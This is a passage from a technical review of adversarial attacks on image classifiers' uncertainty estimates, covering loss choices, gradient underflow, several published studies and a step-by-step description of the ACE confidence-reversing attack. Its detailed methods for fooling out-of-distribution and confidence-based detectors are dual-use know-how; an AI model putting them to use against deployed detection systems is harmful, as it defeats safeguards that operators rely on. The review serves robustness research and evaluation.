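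L_lower = −ln p̄_c

The attacker minimises this loss, which reaches zero when the average gives class c all the probability. Any class could serve as c, but Ledda and colleagues choose the predicted class because it already has the highest probability. Zeng and colleagues also use the predicted class and update it at every step. They argue that this requires a smaller change to the image than fixing some other class in advance.

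The choice matters because the prediction for an image usually has to become less certain before it changes class. Suppose a two-class network gives the first class a probability of 0.9, so the entropy is 0.33 nats. If the attacker aims for the second class, the entropy rises to 0.69 when the classes tie and returns to 0.33 only when the second class reaches 0.9. Ledda and colleagues observed this rise and fall in their experiments and found that an attacker should keep the version of the image with the lowest uncertainty, whereas an ordinary label-changing attack keeps one that the network misclassifies.

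A low value of L_lower guarantees a low entropy. For example, if p̄_c is 0.95 and there are ten classes, the entropy is at most 0.31 nats, which it reaches when the other nine classes share the remaining 0.05 equally. Minimising the members' disagreement does not guarantee a low entropy, because the members can all agree on an uncertain prediction.

To raise the entropy, the attacker can minimise the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution:

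L_raise = −(1/K) Σ_k ln p̄_k

L_raise is smallest when every class has probability 1/K. One of Arce and colleagues' attacks uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a target distribution to the prediction. This divergence differs from L_raise only by the constant ln K when the target is uniform, and it equals L_lower when the target puts all its probability on class c. In both cases, its gradient is the same as that of the corresponding loss. Their other attack minimises the squared distance to the uniform distribution, Σ_k (p̄_k − 1/K)².

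The table compares these losses for a single network with two classes. Each gradient is the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the more likely class's logit.

| Top probability | Entropy (nats) | Gradient of entropy | Cross-entropy to uniform | Squared distance to uniform | Cross-entropy to predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.693 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.490 |
| 0.82 | 0.471 | 0.224 | 0.320 | 0.189 | 0.180 |
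| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.045 | 0.490 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.00092 | 0.49990 | 0.00020 | 0.00010 |

With two classes, the entropy gradient is p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the top probability. At p = 0.9999, this is only 0.00092. To raise the entropy, an attacker can instead minimize the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, whose gradient is p − 1/2, or 0.4999, about 540 times as large. The squared distance to uniform has an even smaller gradient than the entropy. To lower the entropy, an attacker can minimize the cross-entropy to the predicted class, which has a strong gradient near p = 0.5, where the entropy gradient fades. The cross-entropy gradient becomes weak only when the network is already confident, and by then the attack has succeeded.

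*Get Confused Cautiously* (2024), a paper on making language models forget particular texts, also finds that the gradient is much smaller for entropy than for a loss with smoothed labels. It describes the smaller gradient as an advantage because training is more stable.

Cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, used as a surrogate for entropy, can rank two predictions differently from entropy itself. With ten classes, suppose one prediction gives 0.91 to the top class and 0.01 to each of the others. Its entropy is 0.50 nats and its cross-entropy to uniform is 4.2. A second prediction splits nearly all the probability evenly between two classes and leaves one millionth to each of the other eight. Its entropy is higher, at 0.69, but its cross-entropy to uniform is 11.2, because the logarithm of a very small probability is a large negative number. An attacker who minimises this surrogate to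 raise the entropy would prefer the first prediction, even though the second is more likely to trigger a rejection. The attacker can therefore benefit from computing the real entropy at every step and keeping the image with the highest value.

### One loss for the average or one for each member?

With several networks, the choice of loss affects the direction of each step as well as the size of the gradient. The two members introduced earlier, A and B, output (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.20, 0.20, 0.60), so their averaged prediction favours class 1. The signs below show how each logit moves when the attacker takes a small step to lower the loss.

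| Loss | Member | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | A | +0.066 | −0.062 | −0.003 |
| Entropy | B | +0.031 | −0.050 | +0.018 |
| Cross-entropy to class 1 | A | +0.233 | −0.156 | −0.078 |
| Cross-entropy to class 1 | B | +0.178 | −0.044 | −0.133 |

The fastest way to lower the entropy at first is to increase B's logits for both class 1 and class 3 at the expense of class 2, the weakest class in the average. But this does not resolve the disagreement between A and B. If A became certain of class 1 and B of class 3, the entropy would remain at 0.69 nats, with a gradient of zero. Minimizing the cross-entropy to class 1 instead pushes B away from class 3 immediately.

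But this loss can fail too if one member disagrees confidently. The attacker can take the cross-entropy of the averaged probability, as Ledda and colleagues do, or compute each member's cross-entropy and average the results. Jensen's inequality relates the two:

−ln p̄_c ≤ −(1/M) Σ_m ln p_mc

If the attacker drives the average of the members' losses to zero, the loss of the averaged prediction also goes to zero, because it is never larger. The derivative of the average loss with respect to z_mj, member m's logit for class j, is (1/M)(p_mj − 1[j = c]). For the loss of the averaged prediction, this derivative is multiplied by p_mc/p̄_c, the member's probability for class c divided by the ensemble's.

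Suppose four members give class c a probability of 0.99 and the fifth gives it 0.0001. The ensemble's average is 0.792, so the loss of the averaged prediction scales the fifth member's gradient by 0.0001/0.792, or about 1/8,000. An attack using this loss responds mostly to the four members that already agree and hardly moves the fifth. The average of the members' individual losses responds most to the fifth, so it is the safer choice for an entropy-lowering attack, which must make every member agree.

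*Strength in Numbers* (2018), a study of adversarially trained ensembles, raises a similar concern about attacks that change the label. Each member applies its own softmax before the ensemble averages the outputs, and a saturated softmax can hide the gradient. As a check, the study also attacked the members' logits directly and kept doubling the number of attack steps until accuracy stopped falling.

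Giving each member a separate loss is stricter than necessary for raising the ensemble's entropy. The loss pushes every member towards a uniform output, but the entropy would also be high if members confidently predicted different classes.

### Sign steps and numerical underflow

The factor of 540 matters less for FGSM and PGD under an L∞ budget, because they use only the sign of each pixel's gradient. In a two-class network, every loss in the comparison depends on the image only through the difference between the two logits, so the losses' pixel gradients are multiples of one another. As long as neither gradient is zero, a sign step that raises the entropy is identical to one that lowers the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. Scaling the gradient to a fixed length, as is usual under an L2 budget, also makes the two steps identical.

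However, sign steps cannot restore the balance between ensemble members, because they take the sign only after summing the members' gradients. A member that confidently predicts a different class from the others therefore has almost no influence on the step if its gradient is tiny.

An attack that uses the sign of the entropy gradient cannot change the image when the computer rounds that gradient to zero, because the sign of zero is zero. Networks usually run in single precision, which stores about seven significant digits. With a logit gap of 18 between two classes, the second class has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and the first rounds to exactly 1. With a gap of 110, the second probability is too small for the number format and becomes exactly 0, which is called underflow. Every term of the entropy gradient is then zero, and taking more steps does not help.

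Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that a network can seem robust only because the attack's gradients vanish. They ran a label-changing attack on a single CIFAR-10 network, using 100 steps of PGD within an L∞ budget of 0.031 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Almost all entries of the gradient were zero, and the attack barely worked. Dividing the logits by a constant, which does not change the network's decisions, made the attack much more effective.

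Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, trace the error to the gap between the two largest logits. To remedy it, they multiply each image's logits by t/Δ, where Δ is that gap and t is a chosen constant, and treat the multiplier as fixed when computing the gradient. An earlier version used t = 1, which would give a two-class network a top probability of 0.73. Yu and colleagues instead derive t from their error analysis, and report stronger label-changing attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

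Rescaling causes more problems in an attack on entropy. It preserves the order of a single network's classes but changes their probabilities, so the attacker is no longer optimising the entropy that the detector computes. In an ensemble, it can also change which class has the highest average probability. The rescaled loss is therefore another surrogate, and the attacker has to check the final image using the ensemble's unscaled entropy.

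The code that averages the members' predictions can also cause numerical problems. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined a defence that took the logarithm of its combined prediction and applied another softmax, after which the attack's loss took a second logarithm. The paper describes this chain as "exceptionally numerically unstable" and as a suspected cause of the attack's gradient problems. An ensemble attack that needs ln p̄_k can reduce this risk by working with the members' log-probabilities throughout, instead of averaging rounded probabilities and then taking the logarithm.

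### What averaging demands of the attacker

To bring the entropy close to zero, an attacker must win over every member. Suppose the average gives class c a probability of at least 1 − η. Member m's shortfall is 1 − p_mc, and the shortfalls of all M members add up to M times the average shortfall, which is at most Mη. No shortfall is negative, so no single one can exceed that total. Therefore

p_mc ≥ 1 − Mη for every member m

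If the five members of an ensemble assign class c an average probability of 0.99, each member must assign it at least 0.95. A member can assign exactly 0.95 only if the other four assign 1.

A high detection threshold loses much of the protection that comes from requiring all members to agree. For the entropy of a five-member ensemble to fall to 0.1 nats, the average probability of one class must be at least 0.98, so every member must give that class about 0.90 or more. At a threshold of 0.5 nats, an average just over 0.80 can be enough, so the entropy can fall below the threshold when four members are certain of a class and the fifth gives it almost no probability.

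An attack can raise the entropy by making individual members uncertain or by making them certain of different classes. If five members are each certain of a different class, the entropy is ln 5 = 1.61 nats, as mentioned earlier. But the attacker does not have to affect most of the ensemble. If three members remain certain of the correct class and the other two become certain of two different wrong classes, the entropy is 0.95 nats. The ensemble still predicts the correct class, but a system with an entropy threshold of 0.5 nats rejects the image.

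The example of members A and B uses invented numbers to show how an attack lowers the entropy. Before the attack, the predictive entropy is 1.05 nats, above the threshold of 0.5, so the system rejects the image. The attacker chooses class 1, the ensemble's current prediction, and perturbs the image until the outputs are as follows.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
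| Member A | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Member B | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Average of A and B | 0.94 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.27 |

The system now accepts the image as class 1. The mutual information dropped from 0.17 to 0.01 nats, so a detector based on disagreement would register almost nothing unusual either. The agreement bound here requires at least 0.88 from each member, and B is only slightly above that.

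B had to change the most because it originally predicted class 3. Its logit for class 1 was 1.10 below its logit for class 3 and is now 3.12 above it, a shift of 4.22. On a CIFAR-sized image with 3,072 pixel values and an L∞ budget of 8/255, a sign step would achieve that shift if the logit difference had an average gradient magnitude of about 0.044 per pixel value and the gradient stayed constant throughout the step. But the same perturbation also has to work on A, and wherever the two members' gradients have opposite signs, a pixel change that moves one member toward the attacker's goal moves the other away from it.

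## How are unfamiliar images made to look familiar?

Three studies between 2020 and 2023 made unfamiliar images look familiar to ensembles trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, each using full knowledge of the networks' weights. Their results range from a modest fall in entropy to a complete loss of detection, and much of this variation comes from differences in attack strength.

### Pushing an image towards the class already predicted

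The simplest attack makes the ensemble more certain of whatever it already predicts. Zeng and colleagues tested it in 2022 on two common dataset pairs. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and attacked images of letters from notMNIST, then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked images of house numbers from SVHN. They used PGD with the surrogate loss described earlier, the cross-entropy to the currently predicted class.

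The budget was 0.1 for the letters and 0.016 for the house numbers on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 and 4 of the 255 brightness steps. Zeng and colleagues measured the mean entropy and the rejection rate, which is the share of images whose top probability stays below 0.9. With ten classes, a top probability of 0.9 implies an entropy between 0.33 and 0.54 nats, so this rule behaves much like an entropy threshold in that range.

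They attacked plain ensembles and ensembles whose members had also trained on FGSM-perturbed copies of the familiar images, as in the original ensemble recipe.

| Ensemble | Unfamiliar images | Entropy before and after (nats) | Rejection rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | notMNIST | 0.42 → 0.26 | 44% → 26% |
| Adversarially trained, ε = 0.1 | notMNIST | 0.65 → 0.49 | 60% → 44% |
| Adversarially trained, ε = 0.2 | notMNIST | 0.72 → 0.58 | 65% → 52% |
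| Plain | SVHN | 0.45 → 0.34 | 53% → 43% or 39% |
| Adversarially trained, ε = 0.016 | SVHN | 1.01 → 0.65 | 93% → 65% |
| Adversarially trained, ε = 0.031 | SVHN | 1.30 → 1.03 | 98% → 90% |

The paper gives two rejection rates for the plain ensemble on attacked SVHN images, 0.43 in one table and 0.39 in another, although the entropy is the same in both.

The plain ensembles were poor detectors even before the attack. At this threshold, the MNIST ensemble accepted 56% of the letters, and the attack raised that to 74%. Arce and colleagues also found notMNIST letters hard to attack. With their Bayesian network, lowering the letters' entropy was harder than raising the entropy of digits.

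On SVHN, the attack moved 28% of images across the threshold for the ensemble adversarially trained at 0.016, compared with 10% or 14% for the plain ensemble. This happened even though the adversarially trained ensemble had a higher entropy after the attack (0.65 nats) than the plain ensemble had before it (0.45 nats). One of the images that crossed the threshold was a house number 6, which the adversarially trained ensemble classified as a dog with more than 90% confidence.

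The figures also cover only unfamiliar images. Adversarial training may have raised the entropy of ordinary CIFAR-10 images too. If it did, the operator would need a higher threshold to keep accepting them, which would remove some of the apparent protection. A 98% rejection rate on house numbers is of little use if the system also rejects half of the CIFAR-10 images. Without entropies for the familiar images, readers cannot calculate an AUROC or tell how much of the improvement is real.

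Zeng and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on three methods that each use a single network. The most fragile on SVHN was SNGP, which combines a network with an approximate Gaussian process (a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data). Its entropy fell from 1.04 to 0.04 nats and its rejection rate from 90% to 2%. The plain ensemble lost far less, but the results at larger budgets make it doubtful that five networks are safer than one.

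### When a larger budget makes the attack worse

When Zeng and colleagues allowed larger changes to the SVHN images, the plain ensemble became *less* certain.

| Budget | Plain | Adversarially trained, ε = 0.016 | Adversarially trained, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.45 | 1.01 | 1.30 |
| 0.016 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 1.03 |
| 0.031 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| 0.063 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.75 |

At the largest budget, the attack backfired, raising the share of images that the plain ensemble rejected from 53% to 76%.

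This rise must come from the attack, not the ensemble. Every perturbation that fits within 0.016 also fits within 0.063, so an attacker with the larger budget could reuse the smaller perturbation and get 0.34 nats. The lowest achievable entropy therefore cannot rise as the budget grows, and if the measured entropy does rise, the attack has missed perturbations that would lower it. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the best ε differs between datasets, which makes sense if ε is the length of a step, but not if it is an upper limit on the size of the perturbation.

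Overshooting is the likely cause, although this is an inference. According to the paper's text, the ensembles faced a single-step attack, to match the single-step FGSM examples used in their training, but the captions of the results describe a ten-step attack. If the text is right, the attack moved every pixel value by the full ε in one step, however large ε was.

An invented two-class example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose that moving all pixels by s brightness steps along the initial gradient's signs makes the gap between the two logits

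1.5 + 0.2s − 0.02s²

The gap peaks at s = 5 and then shrinks, but a single-step attacker expects it to keep growing because the gradient at the start contains only the 0.2. The entropy is 0.48 nats at the start, 0.37 after 4 brightness steps, 0.40 after 8 and 0.67 after 16. An attacker who took smaller steps and kept the lowest-entropy image would not end with a higher entropy than at the start.

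The rest of the results mostly fit this explanation. On SVHN, the entropies of the three single-network methods, which faced the ten-step attack, kept falling or stayed nearly level as the budget grew. The adversarially trained ensembles also became more certain at larger budgets, perhaps because training on FGSM examples made their outputs change more evenly, so that one gradient stayed accurate over a longer distance. But on notMNIST, the attack also overshot against the ensemble trained at 0.2, whose entropy rose from 0.53 nats at a budget of 0.2 to 0.73 at 0.3, just above the 0.72 it had without an attack.

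A real attacker has no reason to stop after one step, even if matching the attack to the training method may seem fair as an experiment. The plain ensemble's entropy of 0.34 nats may therefore not be the lowest an attacker can reach.

### A longer attack on five networks

Ledda and colleagues used a much longer attack in 2023, running PGD for 150 steps of 0.002 each within L∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. They attacked separate ensembles of five ResNet-18s, five ResNet-34s and five ResNet-50s, all trained on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they also attacked Monte Carlo dropout, both in networks trained with dropout and in networks where dropout was added after training.

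They compared three losses. The *minimum-variance attack* makes the members agree by minimising the variance of their predictions:

V = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk² − Σ_k p̄_k²

V is zero when every member outputs the same probabilities. The successful attack on members A and B reduced V from 0.125 to 0.001. But V would also be zero if both members output their average from before the attack, (0.45, 0.20, 0.35), and the entropy would still be 1.05 nats.

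The *auto-target attack* pushes the averaged prediction towards the most likely incorrect class. It comes from a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner, who wanted to both change the label and evade a detector based on dropout. According to Ledda and colleagues, that attack got past the detector 98% of the time but needed notably large perturbations.

As described earlier, an attack that changes the label first raises uncertainty. In an ensemble, the members may also switch at different moments. If five members all start out certain of the correct class, V is 0.32 and the predictive entropy is 0.50 nats after one has switched to the target class. With two or three switched, V is 0.48 and the entropy is 0.67 nats. Both return to zero only when the last member has switched, so an attack that runs out of budget halfway leaves the image looking more suspicious than before.

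An unfamiliar image belongs to none of the classes the ensemble was trained on, so this detour serves no purpose. The *stabilizing attack* avoids it by targeting the class that the ensemble already predicts, as Zeng and colleagues did.

On familiar CIFAR-10 images, the stabilizing attack lowered the entropy of the averaged prediction further than the minimum-variance attack, and neither reduced accuracy. Ledda and colleagues call this entropy "aleatoric", but this report calls it total uncertainty because it includes disagreement between the members. At 8/255, every attack reduced the ensemble's variance to around 10⁻⁶, while the variance of the network trained with dropout stayed around 10⁻⁴.

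The test of unfamiliar images used a mixture of 600 CIFAR-10 images and 900 CIFAR-100 images, with the CIFAR-100 images perturbed. The system rejected the most uncertain images first, and its accuracy on the rest was plotted. If every answer on a CIFAR-100 image counts as wrong, accuracy can be at most 40% when the system rejects nothing. A perfect detector would reject the 900 CIFAR-100 images first, so accuracy would climb to the classifier's usual level once 60% of the mixture had been rejected. A detector that ranked the images in exactly the reverse order would reject the CIFAR-10 images first and have no correct answers left after rejecting 40%.

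Without an attack, all the methods detected the unfamiliar images adequately. As the attack budget grew, they started to reject CIFAR-10 images before CIFAR-100 ones. Under the stabilizing attack at 8/255, detection failed completely for both the five-member ensemble and the network with dropout added afterwards. The results appear only as curves, so there is no AUROC to compare with other studies, but rejecting CIFAR-10 images first corresponds to an AUROC below 0.5.

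Ledda and colleagues were surprised to find that deep ensembles were the least robust of the methods they tested. The evidence that an ensemble of five can be fooled is good, but the ranking is less secure. A variance of 10⁻⁴ means that the members' probabilities typically lie within about 0.01 of their average, and 10⁻⁶ means within about 0.001. The members agree almost completely in both cases, so the hundredfold difference hardly matters for detection. The difference was also measured on familiar images.

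Some of dropout's apparent resistance may also come from noise in the attacker's gradient, which has little to do with robustness. The gradient is exact for an ensemble, but with dropout the attack estimated it from 30 random versions of the network at a time, while the evaluation drew 100. An attacker can reduce this noise by averaging over more samples.

Ledda and colleagues suggest that more members might make ensembles more robust, at a higher computing cost, but they tested only five.

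### Copying the outputs of a familiar image

An attacker can also pick a familiar image and search for an unfamiliar one that produces the same outputs. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, did this for nine detection methods, including deep ensembles. Their attack starts from an unfamiliar image x′, adds some random noise, and then minimises

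J(x′) = ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

where x is the familiar image and f is a chosen set of values inside the network. For the ensemble, f contains the logits of every member. If J reaches zero, each member gives x′ exactly the probabilities it gives x. The predictive entropy is then identical, and so are the mutual information, the energy and any other score computed from the logits. A defender gains nothing by switching between these scores.

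The ensemble's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.500, the value expected from a perfect match. Every attacked image has the same entropy as its familiar partner, so the two groups of entropies are identical. An attacker who minimised the entropy directly could aim for an AUROC below 0.5 by making the unfamiliar images look more familiar than the truly familiar ones.

The attack ran for 10,000 steps with an L2 budget of 10. Spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-sized image, that budget allows a change of 0.18 per value, or 46 brightness steps, which would be plainly visible on an ordinary photograph. The L∞ budget of 8/255 used by Ledda and colleagues allows an L2 distance of at most 1.74 for an image of this size.

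This test started with random noise, and the attacked images still looked like random noise. The change was not meant to be invisible. The experiment shows that an ensemble can respond to noise as it does to a photograph of a horse, but it doesn't show that a faint change to a photograph of something unfamiliar would have the same effect. The appendix doesn't give the AUROC for the noise before the attack, so we don't know how far the attack lowered it.

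Liang, Ma and colleagues built an unusual ensemble from downloaded networks that another team had adversarially trained, some against L2 and some against L∞ perturbations, with different training settings. The paper gives the number of networks as five in one sentence and six in another, but lists five names. The ensemble classified 89.85% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. One might have expected these differences in training to make the members harder to fool at the same time than networks that differ only in their random initialization.

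The paper argues that such copies should exist because a network reduces an image to far fewer numbers than the image has pixels, so many images must share the same internal values. With six members and ten classes, the attacker has to match 60 logits and can adjust 3,072 pixel values to do so. If the members were linear functions, at least 3,012 independent directions in pixel space would leave every logit unchanged.

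Counting proves that copies exist, but not that one lies near a given starting image. Whether one does depends on the network and the budget, and only the experiments address this. In a test closer to a discreet attack, Liang, Ma and colleagues started from a chest X-ray and tried to match 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They used a single ResNet-18 and an L2 budget of 5, or about 3 brightness steps per value at 224 × 224 pixels. With the top probability as the score, the AUROC was 0.643 after the attack. It fell to 0.500 when they started from noise with a budget of 20.

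A large perturbation budget can also make the attacked image stop being unfamiliar. If the image really does resemble a horse, a detector that accepts it has not obviously made a mistake. In one experiment on a classifier trained to model the images as well as their labels, many of the perturbed noise images came to look like CIFAR-10 pictures, so the attack had to start from a coloured spiral instead.

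### Larger networks and larger images

Large pretrained networks can also be fooled. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) attacked a large vision transformer that had been pretrained on a big image collection and then trained further on CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10 and were hard to detect because the two datasets are similar. With the top probability as the score, the transformer reached an AUROC of 0.943 on unaltered images, but an L∞ perturbation of 1/255 reduced it to 0.275. At that AUROC, an attacked CIFAR-10 image looked more familiar than a real CIFAR-100 image in almost three out of four random pairs.

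The budget is an eighth of 8/255, and image size partly explains why such a small budget was enough. The transformer takes images of 384 × 384 pixels, so Fort enlarged the CIFAR images before attacking them. This gave the attacker 442,368 values to change instead of 3,072. The small budget is therefore not clear evidence that the transformer was much more fragile than a ResNet.

Fort checked this by making the attacker change the original 32 × 32 image, which the system then enlarged. With the Mahalanobis distance as the score, the AUROC under attack was 0.931, compared with 0.413 when the attacker could change every pixel of the enlarged image. The same ε therefore makes the attack much weaker on a small image, and results on CIFAR-sized inputs may understate the danger to systems that use full-sized photographs. But Fort's enlarged images were still small pictures stretched over more pixels,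 so the experiment does not show how well the attack would work on real high-resolution photographs.

The Mahalanobis detector was no more robust on SVHN, an easier dataset, than on CIFAR-10. Before the attack, its AUROC was 0.994 on SVHN and 0.980 on CIFAR-10. The attack reduced its AUROC on SVHN to 0.345.

Fort also combined two networks, a vision transformer and a hybrid of a transformer and a ResNet-50, both taking images of 224 × 224 pixels. The combined detector averaged their distance scores, so this is not a test of predictive entropy. It did hold up better than its parts:

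| Score | Transformer | Hybrid | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.977 → 0.561 | 0.970 → 0.549 | 0.979 → 0.687 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.969 → 0.698 | 0.971 → 0.685 | 0.977 → 0.786 |

The relative version subtracts the image's distance to the training data as a whole. The paper reports a 9-point loss for the combined detector with this score, but the loss calculated from its own figures is 19 points.

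These numbers are encouraging for averaging, but Fort recorded them partway through the attack. He took 30 steps of 0.0003 on 128 images without limiting the size of the perturbation, and recorded each image's score when the perturbation reached 1/255, after about 13 steps. An attacker limited to 1/255 would keep searching within that limit, against both the single networks and the pair. These results don't show how much of the pair's advantage would then remain.

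More recent tests of single networks give even stronger evidence of the basic weakness. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) attacked ResNet-18 networks with 40 steps of PGD under L∞ budgets. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, they averaged the AUROC over six unfamiliar datasets, and they followed the same benchmark for CIFAR-100.

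| Training data and score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, top probability | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.038 |
| CIFAR-10, generalised entropy | 0.569 | 0.241 | 0.035 |
| CIFAR-100, top probability | 0.431 | 0.218 | 0.057 |
| CIFAR-100, generalised entropy | 0.470 | 0.233 | 0.059 |

At 8/255, the order of the images is almost completely reversed. With a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the detector based on the top probability also accepted 99.99% of the attacked unfamiliar images. Generalised entropy, a modified form of entropy designed for detection, offered no more protection. The test confirms the older findings about entropy-like scores but doesn't extend them to ensembles of large modern networks, because the networks tested were no larger than those of 2022 and each worked alone.

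### How much of the robustness comes from a weak attack?

The studies differ in almost everything that affects the outcome.

| Study | Networks | Budget | Steps | Outcome on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, Ma and colleagues | Five or six, adversarially trained | L2, 10 | 10,000 | AUROC 0.500, starting from noise |
| Zeng and colleagues | Plain ensemble, SVHN | 0.016 | 1 (captions: 10) | Entropy 0.45 → 0.34 |
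| Ledda and colleagues | Ensemble of five | L∞, up to 8/255 | 150 | CIFAR-10 images rejected before CIFAR-100 |
| Fort | One large transformer | L∞, 1/255 | About 13 of 30 | AUROC 0.943 → 0.275 |
| Stoica and colleagues | One ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | 40 | AUROC 0.251 with top probability |

The most closely matched studies, by Zeng and colleagues and by Stoica and colleagues, both attacked ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 4/255. One attacked an ensemble, which still rejected around 40% of the attacked SVHN images. The other attacked a single network, which ranked most attacked images as more familiar than the real ones. These results don't show that the ensemble made the difference, because one attack probably took a single step and the other took 40, and the studies used different measures and thresholds. Ledda and colleagues found that a five-member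 ensemble also fails when the attack has 150 steps and twice the budget.

Researchers now generally test detectors with longer attacks. *HALO* (2025), which proposes a robust detector, uses 40 steps of 0.5/255 within a budget of 8/255. It also uses black-box attacks, which don't need the network's gradients, to check that the detector doesn't seem robust only because its gradients are of little use to an attacker. *RODEO* (2025) runs PGD for 1,000 steps. Before the attack, a vision transformer separated CIFAR-10 from most other datasets almost perfectly, but under it the AUROC fell close to zero on all of them.

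An attack's steps must be long enough, as well as numerous enough, to use the full budget. *HALO*'s settings let a pixel value travel up to 20/255 in total, well over the limit of 8/255. Ledda and colleagues also attacked DUQ, a single network that measures how close an image's features lie to a centre for each class, but with only 10 steps of 0.001. Starting from the original image, such an attack can move a pixel value by at most 0.01, or about 2.6/255, even if the experiment allows a larger budget.

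They found that DUQ's accuracy on the mixed CIFAR images did not drop to zero at larger budgets, and suggested that unfamiliar images may be hard to move close to a class centre. But their attack was short, which explains the result at least as well. An earlier ten-step attack by Zeng and colleagues, with a budget of 0.063 (about 16/255), cut DUQ's rejection rate on SVHN from 100% to 4%.

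## How are uncertainty estimates on familiar images corrupted?

A classifier also makes mistakes on images from the same source as its training data. A system that refuses uncertain images relies on those mistakes having higher uncertainty than the correct answers. An attacker can undermine this by making wrong answers look certain or correct answers look doubtful. The earliest attacks on uncertainty aimed only to get a deliberately changed label past a detector.

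### Changing the label without raising the alarm

In 2017, Feinman and colleagues proposed a detector for images that an attacker has altered to change the predicted label. The detector runs a network many times with dropout on and flags the image if the outputs vary too much. When attackers did not try to evade it, the detector caught 96% of the altered images at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Carlini and Wagner's attack, described earlier, evaded this detector 98% of the time but needed larger perturbations. Grosse and colleagues later proposed the high-confidence, low-uncertainty attack, which searches for a small change to an image that makes a model choose the wrong class with high confidence and low estimated uncertainty.

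All these attacks have to push the image across a decision boundary, where uncertainty is high. If the classifier already gets the image wrong, the attacker only has to raise its confidence.

### Reversing the confidence and keeping the labels

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, proposed an attack called ACE, for "Attack on Confidence Estimation". It lowers the confidence of correct predictions, raises the confidence of wrong ones and changes no labels. For an ensemble, the confidence is the averaged probability of the predicted class. The attacker treats each image as follows:

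1. Ask the ensemble for its predicted class and compare it with the true class.
2. Compute the gradient of the confidence in the predicted class with respect to the pixels, and keep only the signs.
3. If the prediction is correct, move every pixel value by ε against its sign, which lowers the confidence. If the prediction is wrong, move every value by ε along its sign, which raises the confidence.
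4. Ask for the predicted class again. If it has changed, halve ε and repeat step 3 from the original image, up to 15 times. If the class still changes, leave the image unaltered.

ACE is FGSM with a different loss and a step that shrinks when it would change the label. Because the labels stay the same, accuracy does not change, and monitoring the error rate does not reveal the attack. ACE can also work with very small perturbations, because it does some damage as soon as one wrong prediction becomes more confident than one correct prediction. A label-changing attack must push an image across a decision boundary to succeed on it.

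Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage by the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC. This is the average of the error rates among the classifier's most confident prediction, its two most confident, its three most confident and so on, up to all its predictions. A classifier that gets one of five images wrong has an accuracy of 80% regardless of its confidence, but its AURC depends on where the wrong prediction ranks. If the wrong prediction is the least confident, the error rates are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.20, and the AURC is 0.04. If it is the most confident, they are 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20, and the AURC is 0.46.

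The main ensemble test used ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, and the attacker had full knowledge of their weights. The AURC values are multiplied by 1,000, and ε is the L∞ limit on the perturbation, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Networks | Accuracy | No attack | ε = 0.00005 | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.01% | 69.9 | 86.1 | 269.0 | 555.4 | 582 |
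| 3 | 77.20% | 65.3 | 74.4 | 176.9 | 533.4 | 565 |
| 5 | 77.61% | 63.8 | 71.2 | 154.8 | 523.3 | 559 |
| 10 | 77.82% | 63.0 | 68.8 | 133.7 | 510.5 | 556 |

The last column follows from the accuracy alone. If a classifier with error rate r ranked every wrong prediction above every correct one, all accepted answers would be wrong until coverage reached r. At any higher coverage c, the error rate would be r/c. The area under that curve is

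r + r ln(1/r)

For ten networks, r is 0.2218 and the area is 0.556. If the order were random, the AURC would equal the overall error rate, which is 222 on the table's scale.

At ε = 0.0005, the attack on ten networks roughly doubled the AURC, from 63 to 133.7, though the ensemble's confidence still ranked images better than a random order would. At ε = 0.005, the AURC reached 92% of its worst possible value. Galil and El-Yaniv illustrate such a result with EfficientNet-B0, a single network with an accuracy of 77.67%. When it classified only the 20% of images on which it was most confident, almost all its answers were wrong.

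Larger ensembles resisted ACE better. Their advantage was greatest at the middle budget, where the AURC of ten networks was half that of one, and it had almost disappeared at ε = 0.005. ACE takes only one gradient step, so this comparison may overstate the ensembles' robustness. Galil and El-Yaniv also note that ACE leaves part of its budget unused. For ten networks and a budget of 0.005, the average perturbation after all the halving was 0.0033. They expect an iterative version to do more harm.

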